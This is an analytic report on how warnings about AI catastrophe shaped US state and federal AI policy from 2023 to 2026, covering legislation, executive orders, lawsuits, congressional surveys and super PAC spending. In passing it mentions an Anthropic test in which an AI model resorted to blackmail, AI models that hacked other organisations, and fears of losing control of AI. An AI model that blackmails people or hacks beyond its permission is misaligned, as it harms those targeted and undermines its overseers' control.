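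Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other leading companies already followed, so the law deserves only limited credit for those practices. It may matter more later, if companies are tempted to weaken voluntary safety programmes to keep up with competitors, as Anthropic warned they could be. A company that breaks its published plan now risks a fine.

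### New York

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). ASIS International's *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* gives the act's threshold for critical harm.

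In a statement published by the New York State Senate, Gounardes said that experts and the "literal godfathers of AI" had sounded the alarm about cyberattacks, bioweapons and financial crime, and that this was "exactly why" he introduced the bill. No Californian document credits such warnings so directly. But he was urging people to get the bill finished, and citing scientists helps that case more than citing campaigners. Another of his releases, also from the New York State Senate, cites society's possible loss of control over AI and OpenAI's own finding that its model was "on the cusp" of helping novices recreate a known biological threat. Because OpenAI's finding came from tests of its own product, its influence is hard to separate from that of AI progress.

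The opposition resembled California's. The AI Alliance (2025), speaking for open-source developers, told legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York's position as a centre of AI innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

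Like California's law, the signed version of New York's bill requires developers to review their safety plans yearly and explain changes within 30 days, but it goes further on enforcement. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must describe their plans in detail and pay fees for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can issue rules and must report on AI safety every year.

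Neither law had much of a public enforcement record by late 2026. The duties in New York's law begin on 1 January 2027. California's law took effect a year earlier, but the state's first incident summary is not due until 2027, and individual incident reports are exempt from its public records law. California's technology department has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on which models the law should cover.

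Newsom did sign another bill, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. Opponents had got that subject removed from SB 53. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, said that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems, teamed with agents, posed "real threats to humanity" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). SB 813 had already passed by then, so that week's news can't explain its passage, though it may have made the bill easier to sign.

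### How bills travel between states

The laws look alike partly because the legislators who wrote them talk to one another. Bores founded a private group on the messaging app Signal called "Frontier AI Legislators". When Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* described the group, it had nine members from seven states, including Wiener. Members share and adapt bill wording. They also compare what lobbyists tell them, because Bores and others had noticed that companies were saying different things in different states.

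The group affected at least one provision of the RAISE Act. Bores and Gounardes, the bill's sponsors, thought its section on outside audits had become too weak. They dropped it partly because other members of the group worried that a weak version in New York would become the most that any state could get. This is unusually good evidence of influence because Bores made the decision and described a specific change, though he also had reason to present a retreat as a strategic choice.

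If several more states pass similar laws, counting each as a separate response to the warnings would be a mistake, because most may be copies of one or two bills. State legislators also hoped to shape a national standard. Meanwhile, Congress considered proposals to override state laws, and AI companies spent heavily against some of the candidates who had written them.

All nine members were Democrats. But two Republicans were among the RAISE Act's 17 sponsors in the New York Senate, according to BillTrack50, and Kiley, who proposed California's 2018 resolution, was a Republican at the time. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), a study of state laws from 2019 to 2022, found that early AI bills often won support from both parties, partly because their backers used academics as spokespeople. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio may have helped in the same way.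 However, the study's cases came from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and did not concern catastrophe, and the researchers think it has since become harder for the parties to agree.

### An experiment on 7,300 legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff directly tested what gets a legislator's attention by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They chose at random which of six emails each office received. One contained a story about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Another contained a story about rivalry between the United States and China.

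In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, emails to legislators that told stories got 34% more engagement than emails that simply described the think tank behind them, and emails with expert information got 28% more. The gap between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition in both parties. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

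None of the emails mentioned extinction, and the experiment measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, not votes. Unlike the story about Williams, a warning about extinction isn't about someone who has already been harmed. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, when legislators who knew little about AI had fewer other ways to learn about it. The experiment makes it plausible that outsiders such as the Center for AI Safety could get California legislators to listen to them, but Wiener's bill is much better evidence that they did.

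### The 2026 lawsuit

Nonprofits have also cited company leaders' warnings in a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

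The warnings matter more to this lawsuit than to any of the bills. Wiener could have defended SB 53 with laboratory tests alone, but the nonprofits are using the leaders' words to argue that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. Those statements don't prove that the models are dangerous, and a judge might see an open warning as the opposite of an unfair practice. Winning an order against five of the world's richest technology companies is also much harder than filing a complaint. Even if the suit fails, the companies' lawyers have a reason to ask executives to say less about extinction in public.

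## Federal policy in the United States, 2023 to 2026

The federal government moved towards oversight of AI in 2023, away from it in 2025 and partly back in 2026. Warnings of catastrophe continued and AI improved throughout, so these changes of direction help to separate the possible causes of federal policy.

### From hearings to repeal

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing scheme that September. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held three closed briefings on AI for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums". Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* attributes both to senators' ignorance of a fast-spreading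 technology, which would have justified briefings even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

President Joe Biden's executive order followed on 30 October. Among other things, it required companies to share safety test results with the government, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which made 85 recommendations in a 253-page report. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls the Take It Down Act the most prominent AI measure Congress has passed. The Act addresses a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent.

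Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The change of president is the obvious explanation, since AI had not become less capable and the scientists who signed the warnings had not retracted them. The repeal also showed how little the 2023 warnings had secured in Washington, because one president can cancel another's order with a signature.

Trump's position seems to have affected Congress too. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back". In June 2026 NOTUS sorted 256 members by their public record on AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about it, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. The categories were rough, and NOTUS removed a dozen names from the "critical" group after it asked members to check their classification and Democrats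 objected to the label.

### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on most state and local regulation of AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes an intense campaign by industry for the ban, including a "seven-figure" advertising purchase by a Meta-funded group. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, opposed the ban, as did Hawley and several other Republican senators. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

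That vote is poor evidence that senators feared catastrophe. A senator could have opposed the ban because they wanted to protect children online, or to protect a state's right to make its own laws, without having any view on superintelligence.

The administration then threatened to sue states over their AI rules. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill to set some national safety guidelines and stop states from regulating AI developers. State laws in California and New York had given companies a reason to want such a bill, because one federal law is easier to follow than many state ones. If the warnings helped produce the state laws, they also put some indirect pressure on Congress.

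### Mythos and the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave only selected users access. A month earlier the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Week's *AI* attributes the change to three developments and puts Mythos first.

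Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do, though neither side's position required a belief that AI could cause human extinction. TechCentral.ie reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was among the hawks, who feared that criminals or China would obtain such models. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily let the government see the models first.

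The first draft of an order would have set up a voluntary testing scheme, with companies submitting models up to 90 days before release. Trump cancelled it on 21 May. "We're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a last-minute push against the order. Musk denied killing it. If Fortune is right, Musk helped to stop the scheme, although he had funded the first AI safety grants because of his fears about AI.

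Executives at several large AI companies then told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models would keep getting more powerful, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Sacks had secured a 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary, Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

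*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which models the scheme covers. The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences, and it does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a move from "AI safety" under Biden to "AI security" and notes that the order provides no new money.

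The timing suggests that Mythos was more likely than the warnings to have prompted the White House to replace Biden's testing rules. The White House replaced them 56 days after Mythos. It had not done so in the nearly fifteen months between their repeal and Mythos, although the warnings continued and a best-selling book about extinction appeared.

The administration soon went further than its own order. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to new safeguards against misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

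These are some of the clearest examples of government restricting AI companies, so they matter to the damage claim. But the restrictions concerned access to finished models more than research, and officials justified them by citing the models' hacking ability. Companies had reason to complain about unpredictability. In August, five Democratic senators protested and asked what standards the administration was using (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They argued that clear standards would preserve companies' incentives to build American models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

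### The reasons officials gave

Officials' stated reasons varied with the action they wanted.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 35 House members ask for a plan to handle software flaws found by AI | Mythos, China, future jumps in ability |
| 13 May | Senator Jim Banks asks the administration about AI oversight | Mythos, China, loss of control, AI companies' own fears |
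| 21 May | Trump cancels the first testing order | America's lead in AI |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker order | Cyber defence, national security, innovation |
| 10 August | Representative Greg Casar and others ask for hearings | AI models that had hacked other organisations |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | Company leaders' admissions, the Hugging Face breach |
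| 10 September | Three senators are negotiating a safety bill | A researcher's resignation and warning, according to anonymous sources |

The two letters of 13 May were different responses to the same model. The House letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), is mostly about finding and repairing flaws and does not mention extinction. It also contains a request to watch for sudden advances, including in AI's ability to do AI research.

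Senator Banks, a Republican from Indiana, called Mythos "only one example of a much broader challenge". In the letter, which his office published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he questioned whether people could keep powerful AI under control. He added that the major AI companies themselves believed superintelligence could pose risks that science cannot yet address. The letter is direct evidence that a warning shaped how an official understood an event.

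The same letter also shows how a warning can encourage a race. Banks accepted that AI might soon improve itself and concluded that America "must reach this threshold before the PRC" (China). Many people who warn about self-improving AI want no one to reach it.

Competition with China can't by itself explain the changes in federal policy, because the argument about it hardly changed. Ted Cruz was already warning the Senate about losing AI leadership to China in 2016, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Republicans have cited the competition to argue for less regulation and more coal power, and Democrats have cited it to argue for limits on chip exports. The competition probably helps explain why the June order was voluntary.

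Later in the year, lawmakers often cited voters as a reason to act on AI. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who wants a special House committee on AI, said AI was often the top issue when he talked to voters at home. After the election, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails. But many of those voters may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction.

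The Federal Trade Commission relied on its existing powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The inquiry, which began in the summer, reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency can investigate whether a company misled its customers without deciding whether AI poses a catastrophic risk.

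### From the breach to Coxon's resignation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, campaigners quickly connected it to older evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test. In *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Public Citizen called the breach a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation.

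On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. Signatories of the statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) linked the statement to alarm over the breach. However, Anthropic had already said in June that the world lacked tools to control the pace, so the breach may have added signatures to an existing idea.

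In a letter of 10 August that began with the summer's incidents, Casar asked for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). On 3 September, Casar and Sanders announced their plan to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders said company leaders had acknowledged losing control of their technology and also referred to the breach.

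Five days later, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that contained a warning not tied to any new incident. Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues who backed him, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Common Dreams.

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. One Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session of Congress. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relates that sources told Semafor Coxon's resignation had largely motivated talks between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, on a safety bill.

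So a public warning can get Congress's attention very quickly. But OpenAI was also urging members to pass a safety law that week, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive company in the Senate talks. The breach was also recent, and if Coxon had written the same post a year earlier, members might have ignored it.

The attention did not lead to a law either. The House had four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of planning broad AI rules. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A week after the resignation, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still found no consensus.

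Some officials were unmoved or irritated. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that people making such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). The Pentagon had spent months worrying about what Mythos could do to computer networks.

Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The warnings, the incidents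 and the election could each explain why his tone softened, but the last statement suggests that his policy changed less.

### Counting members of Congress

In January 2026, before Mythos, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) surveyed the public statements of every member of Congress. Roughly 20 of the 535 members, or about 4%, took human-level AI seriously. The survey found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members.

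Of the 21 people Roe names as taking such AI seriously, seven worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. The other 14 showed at least some concern about safety, although Roe marks several of them as doubtful or partial cases.

Roe used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for members' statements and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each member on attitudes to human-level AI, existential risk and China. Roe did not read all the statements, but checked the quotes in the article and a sample of the scores, which Roe called noisy. A failed search doesn't prove that a member had never spoken about AI, and a reader who worked in politics pointed out that what members say can differ from how they vote.

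A later count, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), is far higher. By 19 November, Amram had found statements taking catastrophic risk seriously from 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress, or about 30% of all members. Claude graded the statements, and Amram then checked nearly all the grades for senators but fewer of those for representatives.

The rise from 20 members in Roe's count to 162 in Amram's does not establish that concern grew eightfold, because Roe asked about human-level AI and Amram about catastrophe, their grading rules differed, and the election had changed the membership. Roe's 14 members with safety concerns are a closer comparison, which makes the apparent growth larger. Some of the growth is surely real, since dozens of members spoke up in one week of September. The two counts are not enough to tell how much of the increase was due to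 Mythos, the breach, Coxon or the voters.

### Campaign money

The prospect of regulation also produced organised opposition. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million to oppose candidates who favoured regulation, according to GZERO Media. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, supports safety rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.

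The industry network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him in the June Democratic primary and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take cues from either side.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that a backlash against them had increased his support. The $19 million spent on his behalf is a simpler explanation for his rise. Public First's co-leader, Brad Carson, called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in a report that Encode AI reposted. The race probably did reassure other politicians that safety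 groups could match the industry's money, but Carson had a strong incentive to call it a victory.

Both sides did well in their other primaries. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 28 when CNBC counted, and Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost. Such records mean little if a group mostly backs favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose method Leading the Future copied, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

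By late October, AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Sledge attributed the change in tactics to a backlash from voters in both parties in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, put total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Groups that wanted stricter rules, including some more concerned with corporate power than with catastrophe, spent the other $44.4 million. A more widely quoted figure of $250 million, from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, is mostly cryptocurrency money.

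Leading the Future lost all three general election races that Gage classed as competitive. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But the record of Public First's own candidates depended heavily on their party. The table covers only the candidates Gage names, so it omits Leading the Future's unnamed winners in safe seats.

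| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First (pro-safety) | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which side backed them. In one Florida district the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety group. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI laws, won with Public First's support, but he ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win.

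Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and that wave explains these results better than AI does. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures, such as those on data centres, but he thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The day after the election, he expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so a law that Trump opposed would still need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

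### Whether incidents alone would have been enough

Mythos would have frightened officials even if nobody had ever warned of extinction. Within three days, news outlets reported that Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had warned bank executives about it. Japan set up a financial task force later that month. Finance ministries ordinarily deal with threats like a program that can break into banks, and governments already restrict other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

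The House letter provides a rough test. If earlier concern about AI prepared members to act, those on Roe's January list should have been more likely to sign it. Five of the 14 representatives on the list signed (36%), compared with 30 of the other 421 (7%). All five who signed had shown concern about safety. None of the five representatives Roe described as mainly concerned with China signed.

This supports the idea of preparation, but the numbers are tiny, and expertise could explain both the early concern and the signatures. Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying machine learning. Thirty of the 35 signatories were not on the list, so Mythos evidently persuaded many people who had said little about human-level AI.

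Some House members were asking about loss of control before the incidents. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda asked whether a government might lose control of a superintelligence, and Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research. He signed the Mythos letter eleven months later and worked with Lieu on a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

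Hawley and Blumenthal also had a bill ready, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, dated 29 September 2025 according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal testing and require plans for evaluating "existential" risks. Without the earlier warnings, Congress would probably have had fewer such proposals to turn to in 2026.

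The 35 House members wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help evaluate new models. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it instead of closing it.

Mythos was also partly connected to the warnings. Officials learned of its abilities because Anthropic, whose founders had long worried about AI catastrophe, tested for them, published the results and limited access to the model. A less worried company might have released a similar model without saying much about what it could do. Governments would then have found out from attacks, which would have been at least as alarming but left less time to prepare.

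Sacks, an opponent of regulation, attributed more influence to the campaigners than most people did. He complained that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". He may have exaggerated their influence to discredit the order, and the order that Trump signed contains little that they had asked for. Mythos alone is enough to explain its cyber measures. The warnings more plausibly explain the proposals that go beyond cybersecurity, such as kill switches, checks for loss of control and a ban on superintelligence, but Congress had passed none of these by early December.

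At a House roundtable nine days after the Mythos announcement, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Robert Atkinson, whose think tank had given AI "alarmists" its Luddite Award a decade earlier, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then urged the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research".
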